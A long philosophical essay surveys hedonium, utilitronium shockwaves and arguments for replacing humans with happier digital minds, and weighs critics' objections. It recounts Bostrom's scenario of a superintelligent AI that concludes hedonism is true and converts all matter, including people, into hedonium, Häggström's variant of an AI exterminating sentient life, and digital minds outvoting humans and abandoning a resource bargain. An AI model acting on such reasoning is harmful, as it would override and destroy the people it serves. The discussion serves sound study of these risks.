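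In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce gives another reason why a higher baseline of happiness attracts people while uniform bliss appeals to almost no one. People expect uniform bliss to dissolve the self, whereas a person with a higher baseline would seem to keep most of their values and memories. Pearce is not sure that this continuity is real or that it matters morally.

A strict hedonist can accept gradients, meaning varying levels of pleasure, only as a means. Eighty years at an average of 85 units of pleasure a year contain 6,800 units, while eighty years at a constant 100 contain 8,000. Pearce says even classical utilitarians must work for gradients in the foreseeable future, because somebody has to stay alert enough to look after the world. If machines could look after it, the hedonist would have no reason left to prefer gradients.

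Pearce himself is a negative utilitarian, who holds that morality is about preventing suffering, not creating pleasure. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, though in practice he wants the law to protect life. He objects to classical utilitarianism because it lets enough pleasure outweigh any amount of pain. In one thought experiment, a genie offers Pearce enormous growth in his own pleasure in return for somewhat slower, but still enormous, growth in Raal's suffering. A classical utilitarian would have to accept this bargain, which Pearce calls obscene.

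Most of Pearce's programme would not overrule anyone now alive, because it changes the genes of people who do not exist yet. But he also suggests in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that a later society may consider it cruel to deliberately re-create today's unhappier states of mind, and outlaw it. Someone who chose to mourn as her grandparents did would then be breaking the law, even if she understood what she was choosing.

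Pearce thinks the main obstacle to his project is status quo bias. He asks people to imagine discovering aliens who have lived in gradients of bliss for generations, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of us would urge them to bring suffering back. That seems right, and it is good evidence that few people value suffering for its own sake. But the thought experiment leaves open whether the aliens would be entitled to abolish our suffering without asking us.

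### Hedonium

Pearce's preferred future is still full of people and animals. In March 2012, Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* considered what a hedonist might make instead. He used "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that does the same with pain. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits him with introducing the word "hedonium". Pearce's "utilitronium" can mean the same thing as hedonium, but some writers use it for whatever a utilitarian values most, including satisfied preferences.

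Shulman starts from the fact that life uses very little of the available energy. The Sun puts out vastly more than all the nervous systems on Earth consume, and future computers might run the equivalent of those nervous systems far more cheaply. If a civilisation spent even a modest part of a galaxy's energy on hedonium or dolorium, the result would swamp the pleasure and pain of all its humans and animals. A hedonist could therefore estimate the value of the galaxy's future as roughly

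$$W\approx H\,E_{h}-D\,E_{d}$$

where *E* with subscript *h* is the energy that goes into hedonium, *E* with subscript *d* is the energy that goes into dolorium, and *H* and *D* are the units of pleasure and pain that each joule produces.

Shulman expects *H* and *D* to be equal. He thinks evolution explains why pain can seem much stronger than pleasure. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single mating adds only a few, so natural selection made the injury hurt more than the mating pleases. Engineers who built minds for the sake of their feelings would not have this reason to make pain stronger. If he is right, the future is good on balance as long as it contains noticeably more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks even weak benevolence could be enough for that.

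The conclusion depends on the assumption. Suppose a civilisation uses three joules on hedonium for every joule it uses on dolorium. If *H* and *D* are both 1, each four joules yield a net gain of 2. If each joule used on dolorium instead produces five times as much pain, they yield a net loss of 2.

A commenter called gwern doubted the symmetry, because many more physical states are deadly than healthy, and because stimulating a nerve easily causes horrific pain while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage, which is often easy to detect locally, and that artificial minds need not copy this link. His answer removes one reason to expect pain to take fewer resources to produce than pleasure, but it is little evidence that they take the same amount. Magnus Vinding, in a 2022 reply published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, raises the possibility that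 pleasure has an upper limit. If people mainly want to be rid of needs and discomforts, there may be nothing better than perfect contentment, and so no pleasure as intense as the worst suffering.

Another commenter on Shulman's essay pointed out that hedonium and dolorium may tend to appear together. A powerful group that cares only about pleasure is an easy target for blackmail, since a rival can threaten to produce enormous amounts of pain unless the group hands over resources.

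Advocates of hedonium usually imagine spreading it with von Neumann probes, machines that travel to another star, build copies of themselves from the material there and send the copies onwards. Pearce describes a "shockwave" of them moving at close to the speed of light through our galaxy and then its neighbours. The probes could not keep spreading for ever, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Each probe would need to store so much information for navigating and building that instructions for making hedonium would add almost nothing to its load. It could therefore keep pace with a rival that only copied itself, as long as it delayed making hedonium until the frontier had moved on.

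Pearce thinks classical utilitarians have a duty to work for the shockwave now, even if it is thousands of years away, because they give pleasure the same weight whenever it occurs.

### Many mild pleasures or one enormous one

Knutsson (2017) points out that hedonistic utilitarianism does not require hedonium to be in ecstasy, despite its name. The theory seeks the largest sum of pleasure, and many mild pleasures may add up to more than a few intense ones. In *The potatium shockwave* (2019), the economist Philip Trammell argues that if each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last, robots that maximised pleasure would leave most planets in a mediocre state.

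A simple cost curve shows how this works. Suppose that running a mind at hedonic level *h* takes 1 + *h*² units of resources. The 1 pays for having a mind at all, and the square means that doubling the pleasure quadruples the rest of the bill. With *R* units to spend, a maximiser can run *R*/(1 + *h*²) minds, and their total pleasure is

$$W=\frac{R\,h}{1+h^2}$$

This is greatest when *h* is 1. With 10,100 units to spend, the choices include these:

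| Level of each mind | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The mildly pleased minds produce about five times as much total pleasure as the ecstatic ones. If the fixed amount of resources each mind needs fell from 1 to 0.01, the best level of pleasure per mind would fall to 0.1, making the ideal universe duller. The result is a version of the repugnant conclusion, and Trammell's "potatium" seems to allude to Parfit's muzak and potatoes.

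If time and planets are endless, a probe always does better by starting on a new planet than by perfecting the one it is on. But if a deadline limits the probes to 100 sites with one mind each, they should use all 10,100 of their units to raise every mind to level 10. So the less a maximiser can gain by spreading, the closer its minds come to the ecstasy that people usually associate with hedonium.

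The cost curve could also bend the other way. If a mind with resources *r* has pleasure *r* to the power *p*, then dividing *R* units equally among *n* minds gives

$$W=n\left(\frac{R}{n}\right)^{p}=R^{\,p}\,n^{\,1-p}$$

When *p* is below 1, dividing resources among more minds produces more pleasure, until the fixed amount each mind needs begins to matter. When *p* is above 1, giving everything to a single mind produces the most pleasure. If *p* is 1.5, for example, 10,000 units of resources produce 10,000 units of pleasure when divided equally among 10,000 minds, but a million when given to one. A hedonist who commented on the essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* expects something like this, and imagines connected minds growing ever larger and having immensely rich experiences.

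*Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion* describes the two extremes as a utility monster that uses up most of the reachable universe and a universe full of ecstatic shrimp. Nobody knows which curve relating energy to pleasure is right. Humans are unlikely to be the best choice on any of them, since they did not evolve to turn energy into pleasure efficiently.

### What makes a simple state happy

All these sums depend on pleasure coming in units. Knutsson gives the example of someone wondering whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could invent a unit for each, but the question would have no clear meaning until somebody said what one unit of pride was. He thinks the same is true of Shulman's *H* and *D*. Using just-noticeable differences as the unit, as Edgeworth did, might not help much. A machine designed to pass through as many noticeable differences as possible might not strike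 us as feeling more pleasure, in the morally relevant sense, than a person who passes through fewer.

Engineers would also have to decide which parts of a mind are needed for pleasure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to produce pleasure, using as few resources as possible. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, planning and language. It might also replace repeated calculations with a table of stored answers, or have many minds share most of the same machinery. If the AI's definition of pleasure is wrong, these shortcuts may lead it to fill the universe with devices that feel nothing.

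On Heathwood's definition of sensory pleasure, hedonium would at least need to have beliefs and desires about its own sensations. If pleasure is only a felt quality, something much simpler might be enough.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, raised a related problem in a 2015 post called *Hedonium's semantic problem*. He compared Napoleon commanding his army at Waterloo with a robot doing the same, a simulated Napoleon commanding simulated troops, and a brain that forms by chance in empty space and has identical thoughts. In the first three cases, the thoughts correspond to things in a real or simulated world, so the thinker's predictions can turn out right or wrong. The chance brain's thoughts correspond to nothing, so Armstrong denied that it understands anything about a battle. A tiny circuit that endlessly repeats the pattern of somebody's joy has much the same problem. It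 may need a world to be joyful about, which would make it far larger and less efficient.

Hedonists can reply that some pleasures are not about anything. Pearce says this of orgasm, and it can be true of a good mood too. An isolated circuit could then feel good without understanding anything. But hedonists would still have to explain why its activity is pleasure rather than pain or no feeling at all. With an animal, we can look at what it seeks and avoids, but the circuit does neither.

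### Valuing more than happiness

Many people do not want hedonium, even if it really would be happy. According to LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this discussion, critics of hedonium cite this reaction as evidence that people's basic values do not all reduce to happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and a writer on the dangers of AI, made that argument in a 2007 essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*.

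Yudkowsky recalled a talk by the futurist Gregory Stock, who predicted that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that real science could not compete, and Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to start taking them. In his view, discovery has its full value only when it is real and someone takes joy in it, which is close to Moore's idea of a whole worth more than its parts. He did not claim that discovery is good even if no one enjoys it.

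As an argument about welfare, this adds little to the experience machine, and hedonists can explain it in the same ways. Yudkowsky was more interested in what would happen if a powerful AI had the goal of making people happy. If people value many things and the AI pursues only one, it will give up all the others for the slightest gain in that one. He argued in 2009 that losing even one value could ruin the future. Beings with every human value except a dislike of boredom, for example, might spend eternity replaying one excellent moment.

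*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* develops a similar worry. Maximising pleasure might not produce the future full of happy lives that its advocates often describe. A computer could repeatedly simulate the moment at which a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal. That would probably take much less computing power than simulating the relationship that led up to it.

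Friendship might also be an inefficient use of computing power. If a thousand simulated people all know one another, each needs a mental portrait of 999 others, or 999,000 portraits in total. A thousand people living alone like Robinson Crusoe need to keep track only of trees and rocks. Even if the solitary people were a little less happy, the same computer could run so many more of them that total happiness might be higher. The most computationally efficient pleasure might be that of a butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, in which case a strict hedonist should fill the universe with copies of that butterfly.

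A hedonist may hope that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness requires something like a human life, with plans and a sense of time. The essay argues that this would be a lucky coincidence. It compares the hedonist to someone who thinks that gross domestic product (GDP) is what fundamentally matters, and defends this by insisting that GDP always rises with welfare. If he would stop caring about GDP once the two diverged, it was never what he fundamentally cared about. This is a good argument against anyone drawn to hedonism by the thought of happy people, but not against a hedonist who would be equally pleased with the butterflies.

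One could count pleasure only when it occurs within a life. But this requirement needs a justification, and the obvious one is that something about lives matters besides how they feel. The requirement might also exclude some animals.

A commenter on the essay says he has learned through meditation to enter states of strong physical pleasure at will. He finds that after about ten minutes they become boring, although they are no less intense, and he wants to do something less pleasant. A hedonist could say that boredom is itself unpleasant and lowers the total, or that pleasure includes more than bodily sensation. Otherwise the hedonist must say that the commenter would be better off if somebody made him continue.

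### Aliens who abolish pain

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters regard eating most of their own children as the essence of goodness. The children are conscious and die slowly. The Super Happy People have rid themselves of suffering and cannot bear to know that anyone else suffers. They are far more powerful than the humans or the Babyeaters.

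The humans are horrified by the Babyeaters and begin to plan how to stop them by force. The Super Happy People agree that somebody must stop them, but they are also horrified by humans, who let their own children feel pain. They propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only young that have not yet become conscious, humans would lose physical pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, and the Super Happy People would take on some of the others' values. They ask what the humans think of the plan, but do not offer them the option of staying as they are.

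Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the aliens carry out the plan, and some people kill themselves before it reaches them. In the other, the crew blow up a star to close the route to the rest of humanity. This kills billions of people who live nearby, but it stops the aliens from reaching the others, who can go on living with suffering.

The story makes it hard to defend human refusal by appealing only to a species' right to its own values, because the Babyeaters could make the same appeal. A follower of Mill can distinguish the two cases, because the Babyeaters harm their children, who plainly do not want to be eaten, while an adult human who keeps her capacity for pain harms nobody else. This defense covers only adults, since human children have not agreed to grow up with pain and Mill allowed others to decide what is best for children. If parents may refuse on their behalf, the reason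 must be either that a life with some pain is better for the child or that the decision belongs to the parents.

The Super Happy People bargain and are willing to change themselves to accommodate values they do not share, so they are not strict hedonistic utilitarians. A strict hedonistic utilitarian with the same power would have to do these things only if they increased total pleasure.

### An AI that does what is morally right

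Bostrom's most troubling scenario in *Superintelligence* does not depend on anyone setting out to maximise pleasure. It goes like this:

1. People cannot agree about morality, so they build a superintelligent AI and instruct it to work out what is objectively right and do that.
2. The AI discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, in a form on which only the act with the best total is even permissible.
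3. It therefore sets about turning all the matter it can reach into hedonium. This may involve first making "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and then running pleasant experiences on it.
4. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the AI does not keep them, and everyone dies.

The AI in this story has made no mistake and disobeyed no one. Telling it to do whatever people want, as long as it is morally permissible, would not help, because the theory permits only what the AI did. Its makers built it because they did not trust their own moral judgement, so their horror would not be evidence that it had gone wrong.

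In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström adds that the AI might find that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that people who report being happy are deluded as a result of evolution. The highest attainable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and the AI would try to reach it by exterminating everything that can feel. Häggström doubts that objective morality exists, and suggests instructing the AI to shut itself down, or do something harmless, if it finds none.

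Someone who accepts side constraints will reject the second step. They can also argue that a moral theory is probably false if it requires killing everybody to make room for something happier. A hedonist can dismiss that intuition as a product of evolution, but doing so gives no reason to believe hedonistic utilitarianism.

### Sparing one galaxy

Bostrom did not want humanity to make this sacrifice, so he proposed a compromise. The AI could convert almost everything into hedonium but set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. It would still convert about a hundred billion other galaxies, so the preserve would reduce total pleasure by around one part in a hundred billion. He admitted that anyone who prefers this option does not put acting permissibly above everything else, but he thought the preference was consistent with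 "placing great weight on morality".

Häggström denied this. He imagined Bostrom completing the AI's program and choosing between total conversion and conversion with a preserve. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so only the Milky Way affects how good or bad his choice is. Häggström supposed that it could hold either 10²⁴ beings who thrive or 10⁴⁵ beings who are happier still. For every being who lives in the preserve, Bostrom would be preventing 10²¹ others from existing. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, this would be worse by many orders of magnitude than every other wrong that anyone has done on Earth. Defending the preserve by pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive.

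Häggström seems clearly right, given the theory, because what one part adds to a total does not shrink when the other parts are large. He did not conclude that Bostrom should choose total conversion. He shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve and did not know what he would do himself, but he thought that anyone who chose the preserve should not claim to take that morality seriously.

Bostrom's fraction makes more sense for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in hedonistic utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in a view that values human civilisation. She scores each outcome from 0 to 1 by each theory's own standards. Total conversion scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, for an expected score of 0.9. If sparing the galaxy scores almost 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, its expected score is almost exactly 0.95. But this result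 depends on using the same 0-to-1 scale for both theories. If she counted the beings at stake instead, the 10⁴⁵ would outweigh everything on the other side, and Häggström's objection would apply again.

A defender of rights would say that nobody may kill people to make hedonium, so those who refuse must be spared, whatever share of the universe they occupy. It is not obvious that this argument also protects the whole galaxy around them.

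### Defences and refusals online

Most people who would like to see hedonium spread also want to leave inhabited places alone. The forum post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* proposes converting only lifeless matter outside solar systems that contain life. This would still cover nearly all of the universe, while letting art and culture continue in case existence has some meaning beyond pleasure. The post argues that even a tiny increase in the chance of a shockwave outweighs almost anything else one could work on now. Pearce had suggested a similar compromise, and thought most opponents would not care what happened to matter outside their own world. He wrote that people would probably shrug if asked whether they minded someone turning a rock on the far side of the Moon into blissful matter.

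One commenter on the post wanted much of the universe for art, culture and varied conscious beings, and refused to give up 99.9999 per cent of it. They were willing to let others make hedonium with their own shares, and perhaps to trade. A second commenter thought the plan was a bad idea for anyone not extraordinarily confident in their ethics, and preferred to wait until humanity had reflected for much longer. Waiting would waste a great deal of potential pleasure if hedonium is best, but starting too soon could waste nearly everything if it isn't. A third pointed out that someone who wants hedonium in a thousand years should mainly help humanity survive until then.

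Other defenders argue that people already want hedonium without realising it. On this view, we have learned to associate happiness with variety and human company, much as a man who has only ever seen one-dollar bills might choose the taller of two piles without noticing that the shorter one is made of hundreds. Once we separate happiness from its usual signs, they argue, we should prefer a life spent staring at a blank wall in perfect bliss to an ordinary contented one. The argument adapts the hedonists' old reply to Moore, that people mistake the means to happiness for ends, and directs it at preference utilitarians. But while the man would be glad to learn about the hundreds, many people who understand how pleasant the wall would be still don't want it, and dismissing their choice as confusion disregards their preferences.

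Some people accept that hedonium would be better than any number of wonderful lives but still oppose making it out of anyone who refuses. They object that this would violate property rights, which is an everyday way of expressing a side constraint. On this view, a person's body and belongings are their own, and others may not take them merely because they could put them to better use.

One reply is that property rights matter only because respecting them usually makes people better off, so an agent that could produce hedonium should ignore them. This assumes the utilitarian account of rights, which the objector rejects. Another reply is that nobody has a free choice to respect. Creatures evolved to want to survive and reproduce without choosing those wishes, which keep producing new generations that suffer. On this view, overriding the wishes only replaces one set of imposed wishes with another.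 But if a wish does not count because something caused it, a wish for bliss does not count either, so the argument does not support any plan, including producing hedonium.

The property objection applies more strongly to people's bodies than to stars. Nobody owns a galaxy that no one has reached, so turning it into hedonium would take nothing from anybody. A preference utilitarian would at least have to weigh the wishes of people who want that galaxy for art. A defender of rights needs a further principle for dividing up what nobody owns.

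The person who made the argument about forced programming offered to drop it if every being already alive could choose whether to be converted, while the shockwave converted everyone created afterwards. This would answer the complaint of anyone who refuses today, but any children they had after the shockwave arrived would have no choice.

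## Replacing humans with happier beings: the argument and its critics, 1979–2026

Many advocates of hedonium would leave inhabited worlds alone, but hedonistic utilitarianism gives them little reason to. On the total view, creating a happier being can make up for the loss of an existing one. Philosophers first developed this argument about farm animals.

### Replaceable animals

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer discussed an old defence of eating meat, that pigs benefit from the demand for bacon because hardly any would exist without it. He thought this argument had some force for anyone who accepts the total view. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that has had two pleasant years and would have had two more, then raises another hen that would not otherwise have existed. If the second hen also has two pleasant years, total happiness is the same as if the first had lived on.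 Singer called such animals replaceable. He pointed out that this does not justify factory farming, where the animals' lives are miserable.

Singer exempted persons, meaning beings aware of themselves as existing over time. A person usually wants to go on living and has plans that depend on it. Killing that person thwarts those desires, and making someone else happy does not satisfy them.

This exemption relies on preference utilitarianism, which Singer held at the time, and is doubtful even on that view. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1980 that if satisfied desires are what count, a new person's satisfied desires could make up for the ones that killing thwarts. Singer later replied that a desire is like a debt. Satisfying it only clears the debt, so nobody gains by creating new desires in order to satisfy them. But since no one gets everything they want, this seems to imply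 that every birth makes the world worse, which Singer did not want to accept either.

A hedonist cannot exempt persons on this ground, because for a hedonist only feelings count. If a woman has 40 years left at hedonic level 6, her painless death might make room for someone who will live 40 years at level 7. The exchange would then add 40 units, minus other people's grief and fear. In ordinary life, the grief and fear would probably outweigh the gain.

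### Voluntary extinction

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller applied a similar argument to the whole human species, without any killing. It goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out many human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
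3. The resulting beings will live much better lives than humans do, and will need fewer resources.
4. Making way for them would cost the people now alive comparatively little.
5. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are.
6. So humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial successors.

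Shiller suggests that each generation could have fewer children than the last. He does not recommend force or suicide, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or just the "good and decent thing" to do.

He supports the fifth premise by comparing it with the widely accepted principle that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves. If we keep warming the climate, most of the people who suffer for it would not have existed under a different policy, so we will not have made them worse off. If warming the climate is still wrong, it must be because we chose a worse future when a better one was available. Failing to choose a much better future then looks like the same mistake. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on the total view, because someone will come after us whichever future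 we choose.

The first premise is the most factually uncertain. Shiller assumes it, but concedes that it is reasonable to doubt that we could ever know an artificial mind was conscious. If we grant it, the fourth premise seems the weakest. Shiller considers whether the last humans would be lonely, and answers that they would have their artificial descendants for company. But many people want grandchildren, or want their language or religion to continue, and extinction would frustrate these desires even for someone who dies contented. A preference utilitarian may have to count this as a very large loss to most people alive. A hedonist counts it only to the extent that it makes people feel worse, and so can accept the premise much more easily, although the rest of Shiller's argument doesn't depend on hedonism.

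The other objections Shiller discusses weaken the argument less. If some struggle makes life better, engineers could give their creations the right amount, which is unlikely to be the amount evolution gave us. Medicine might one day perfect human beings, but they would still need a lot of food and space. If diversity is valuable, artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and a few small human communities might be enough to preserve the species, though this reply gives no individual a claim to be part of it.

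Shiller also allows that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

### Killing everyone for a slightly larger total

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) considers what utilitarians should say about replacing people who have not agreed to it. His title refers to an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view, shared by Pearce, that only suffering counts. Painlessly killing every sentient being would end all suffering, so a negative utilitarian seems committed to calling it right. Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem against his own theory in Swedish in 1955, and R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958. Many utilitarians, including Tännsjö, have since used it to argue that pleasure must count as well.

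Knutsson replies that utilitarians who count pleasure have the same problem. He describes two cases:

- In "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with others, such as sentient machines. The future total of well-being would be slightly greater.
- In "Suboptimal Paradise", nobody suffers any more, but someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

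A traditional utilitarian who judges acts directly must say that the killing is right in both cases, unless a better option is available. The side effects that usually count against murder are absent if everyone dies at once and without warning, because nobody is left to grieve or be afraid.

In some cases traditional utilitarians would kill everyone and negative utilitarians would not. Suppose the possible futures look like this:

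| Choice | Pleasure | Suffering | Pleasure minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Kill everyone and replace nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian would replace everyone. A negative utilitarian would prefer to kill everyone without replacing them. If that were impossible, they would leave people alone, because replacing them would increase suffering from 40 to 300.

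Utilitarians can reply that no one will ever face such a choice. Knutsson agrees that there are strong practical reasons to cooperate with people who have other values, and that a careful and peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best by a traditional utilitarian's standards. But he thinks these points help negative utilitarians about as much. Another reply follows Hare, who thought good people should develop a character that rules out such acts. Knutsson answers that this doesn't make the act wrong, and that the best character varies from person to person. Even if it is best for nearly everyone never to consider killing, it might be best for a president or the head of a company to be prepared to kill when enough well-being is at stake.

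Knutsson finds the implications of traditional utilitarianism more objectionable than those of negative utilitarianism, because killing to prevent harm generally seems more acceptable than killing to create something good. He mentions putting down a sick animal and shooting someone who is about to attack the public. These examples don't help the negative utilitarian much, because the animal is better off dead and the attacker is dangerous, whereas killing everyone would include healthy people who threaten nobody and want to live. Knutsson's main conclusion is more modest. He argues that traditional utilitarians cannot use this objection to show that their own theory is better, which seems right, though anyone who accepts side constraints can use the objection against both theories.

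### Nine routes to superhuman welfare

Beings that are only slightly happier than humans would be enough for Knutsson's cases. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that the difference could be enormous. They find the term "utility monster" potentially offensive and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways in which conscious software might qualify:

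| Route | Why digital minds might do better than humans | Theory of welfare it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Anyone with enough hardware can copy a mind almost at once | None in particular |
| Cost of living | They need no food or housing and do not fall ill | None in particular |
| Subjective speed | They might think thousands of times faster, and so fit far more experience into a year | None in particular |
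| Hedonic skew | Boredom and pain need not take up so much of their lives | Hedonism |
| Hedonic range | They might feel pleasures that no human brain can produce | Hedonism |
| Inexpensive preferences | They might want only something trivial, such as that at least fourteen stars exist | Desire theories |
| Preference strength | They might want things more strongly than any human does | Desire theories |
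| Objective goods | They might have greater knowledge, achievements and friendships | Objective-list theories |
| Mind scale | The most efficient size for a mind is unlikely to be exactly the human size | None in particular |

Rejecting hedonism does not rule out super-beneficiaries. Only two of the nine depend on hedonism, and those two also matter to anyone who counts pleasure as one good among several.

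Preference strength is a doubtful route, because the usual mathematical measure of a preference compares it only with the same agent's other preferences. One could give every agent an equal say, but then a thermostat might count as much as a person. Cost of living seems a much more secure route. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, but it would give a digital mind that already exists more years of experience. Speed therefore matters even on person-affecting views, which give no weight to creating new minds.

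Super-beneficiaries also create problems for people who are not utilitarians. Suppose a government shares 100,000 units of income equally among 1,000 people, and each person needs 100 units to live. If 99,000 digital minds join the population, and each needs only 1 unit, the equal share falls to 1, which is enough for the digital minds but leaves the people to starve. If everyone also has one vote, the digital minds can outvote the people 99 to 1.

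One solution is to limit how fast digital minds may copy themselves. This seems unfair if humans may have as many children as they like. Shulman and Bostrom reply that we would restrict human reproduction too if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. That seems a fair test, because we have to consider whether we would accept the same rule for ourselves.

### Three ways to divide the future

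Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Policy A gives all resources to humans.
- Policy B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

A total utilitarian would prefer to give all resources to digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from them than humans do. Giving humans 0.01 per cent and the digital minds the rest would be about 99.99 per cent as good by that standard. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, from an ordinary human perspective, this split may also be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

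That second figure depends on how quickly extra wealth stops helping people. If total resources grow to a billion times what humanity has now, 0.01 per cent of them is still 100,000 times as much as people have today. If welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, policy C gives people five tenfold increases and policy A gives them nine, so C provides 56 per cent of the possible gain. If the curve flattens faster, like the −1/*x* curve used earlier for Edgeworth's shares, C provides more than 99.99 per cent. An estimate of 90 per cent seems reasonable if there is some limit to what one person can use.

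Policy C looks best while nobody knows who will end up in control. If the alternative is an even chance of A or B, each side can expect only about half of what it wants, whereas C gives both nearly all of it. C also hedges against one side being wrong about morality.

Keeping to policy C would be harder. Once super-beneficiaries exist and hold most of the power, they no longer need the bargain. The remaining 0.01 per cent would still produce far more welfare in their hands than in ours, so the argument for giving them the first 99.99 per cent also applies to the rest. Häggström had already made the same objection to Bostrom's idea of sparing one galaxy. Even a strict hedonistic utilitarian who agreed to the bargain sincerely would later have a reason to break it, unless the loss of trust outweighed the gain.

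Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. But this is close to what the World State does in *Brave New World*, with humans as the designers and digital minds as the contented citizens. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's to nature. And a well-designed digital mind might have no buried wishes that conflict with the preferences it was given. The first difference seems more important. It also means a hedonist could not use this defence to justify redesigning humans to accept policy B, since humans already have wishes of their own.

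### Refusing to create them, or to make way

On a strict person-affecting view, nobody has a moral reason to create super-beneficiaries merely because they would be happy. This is a strong objection to the killings Knutsson describes, which are worse for everyone who dies and make no one better off than they would have been, but a weaker one to Shiller's gradual replacement, which might not be worse for anyone.

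The strict view also has trouble with ordinary choices about the future. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, gives the example of a society that can conserve its environment or exploit it:

| Choice | Welfare of people now alive | Welfare of future people |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 |

Different people will exist in the future depending on whether we exploit the environment, so exploiting it makes none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people would still say that exploiting it is worse. A weaker person-affecting view can agree by also giving some weight to total welfare, but then a large enough gain in total welfare can justify replacing humanity. Neither version of the view helps much once super-beneficiaries exist, because our choices can then make them better or worse off.

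In *Humanity's End* (2010), as Shulman and Bostrom describe his view, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that humans have a moral reason to oppose the creation of beings with greater moral status, power and capacity for welfare, because such beings would have a dominant claim on scarce resources. A total utilitarian will reply that not creating them would give up most of the value the future could contain. But a couple seem to do nothing wrong if they decide against another child because they would have to share what they have with it, and Agar's reason is similar. The main weakness of his argument is that it works only if everyone refrains from creating such beings. Once one company or government creates them, the argument seems to imply that their claims are stronger than ours.

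Bernard Williams took a more defiant position in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He denied that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. He argued that there is no "point of view of the universe" from which humans could matter more than other beings, and that it is enough that they matter to us. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the right question for any humans who accepted this reasoning and offered to help the aliens would be which side they were on.

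Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is right. Shulman and Bostrom have a similar worry about partiality. It is common, since governments already do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners, but people have also used such reasoning to defend racial oppression and the abuse of animals. If partiality is justified because we owe more to those who share our lives, it would also cover digital minds who work alongside us.

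Williams explains why a human need not feel obliged to step aside for a happier species. But his argument is addressed to humans, so it gives the aliens, or an AI that belongs to no human community, no reason to spare us. A right not to be killed would give them a reason. Williams's argument also justifies siding with humanity, but not with any particular person, so it offers little protection to someone whom other humans want to override.

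### Counting groups as well as individuals

Hong wants to show that replacing humanity would be worse even if only welfare matters and the right act is always the one with the best results. This is difficult because total and average welfare both rise when ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare, replace one happy human. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, also has to approve of the exchange. If the human's welfare is 1 and each person's welfare counts as its square root, the human contributes 1 and the newcomers contribute 10 each, or 100 altogether. Repeating the exchange would eventually leave no humans.

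Hong's proposal is to give extra weight to worse-off groups. If *x* is the percentage of resources that goes to humans, *y* the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries, and the latter are 1,000 times as efficient, the value of an outcome might be

$$O=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1000\,y}\qquad\text{with}\quad x+y=100$$

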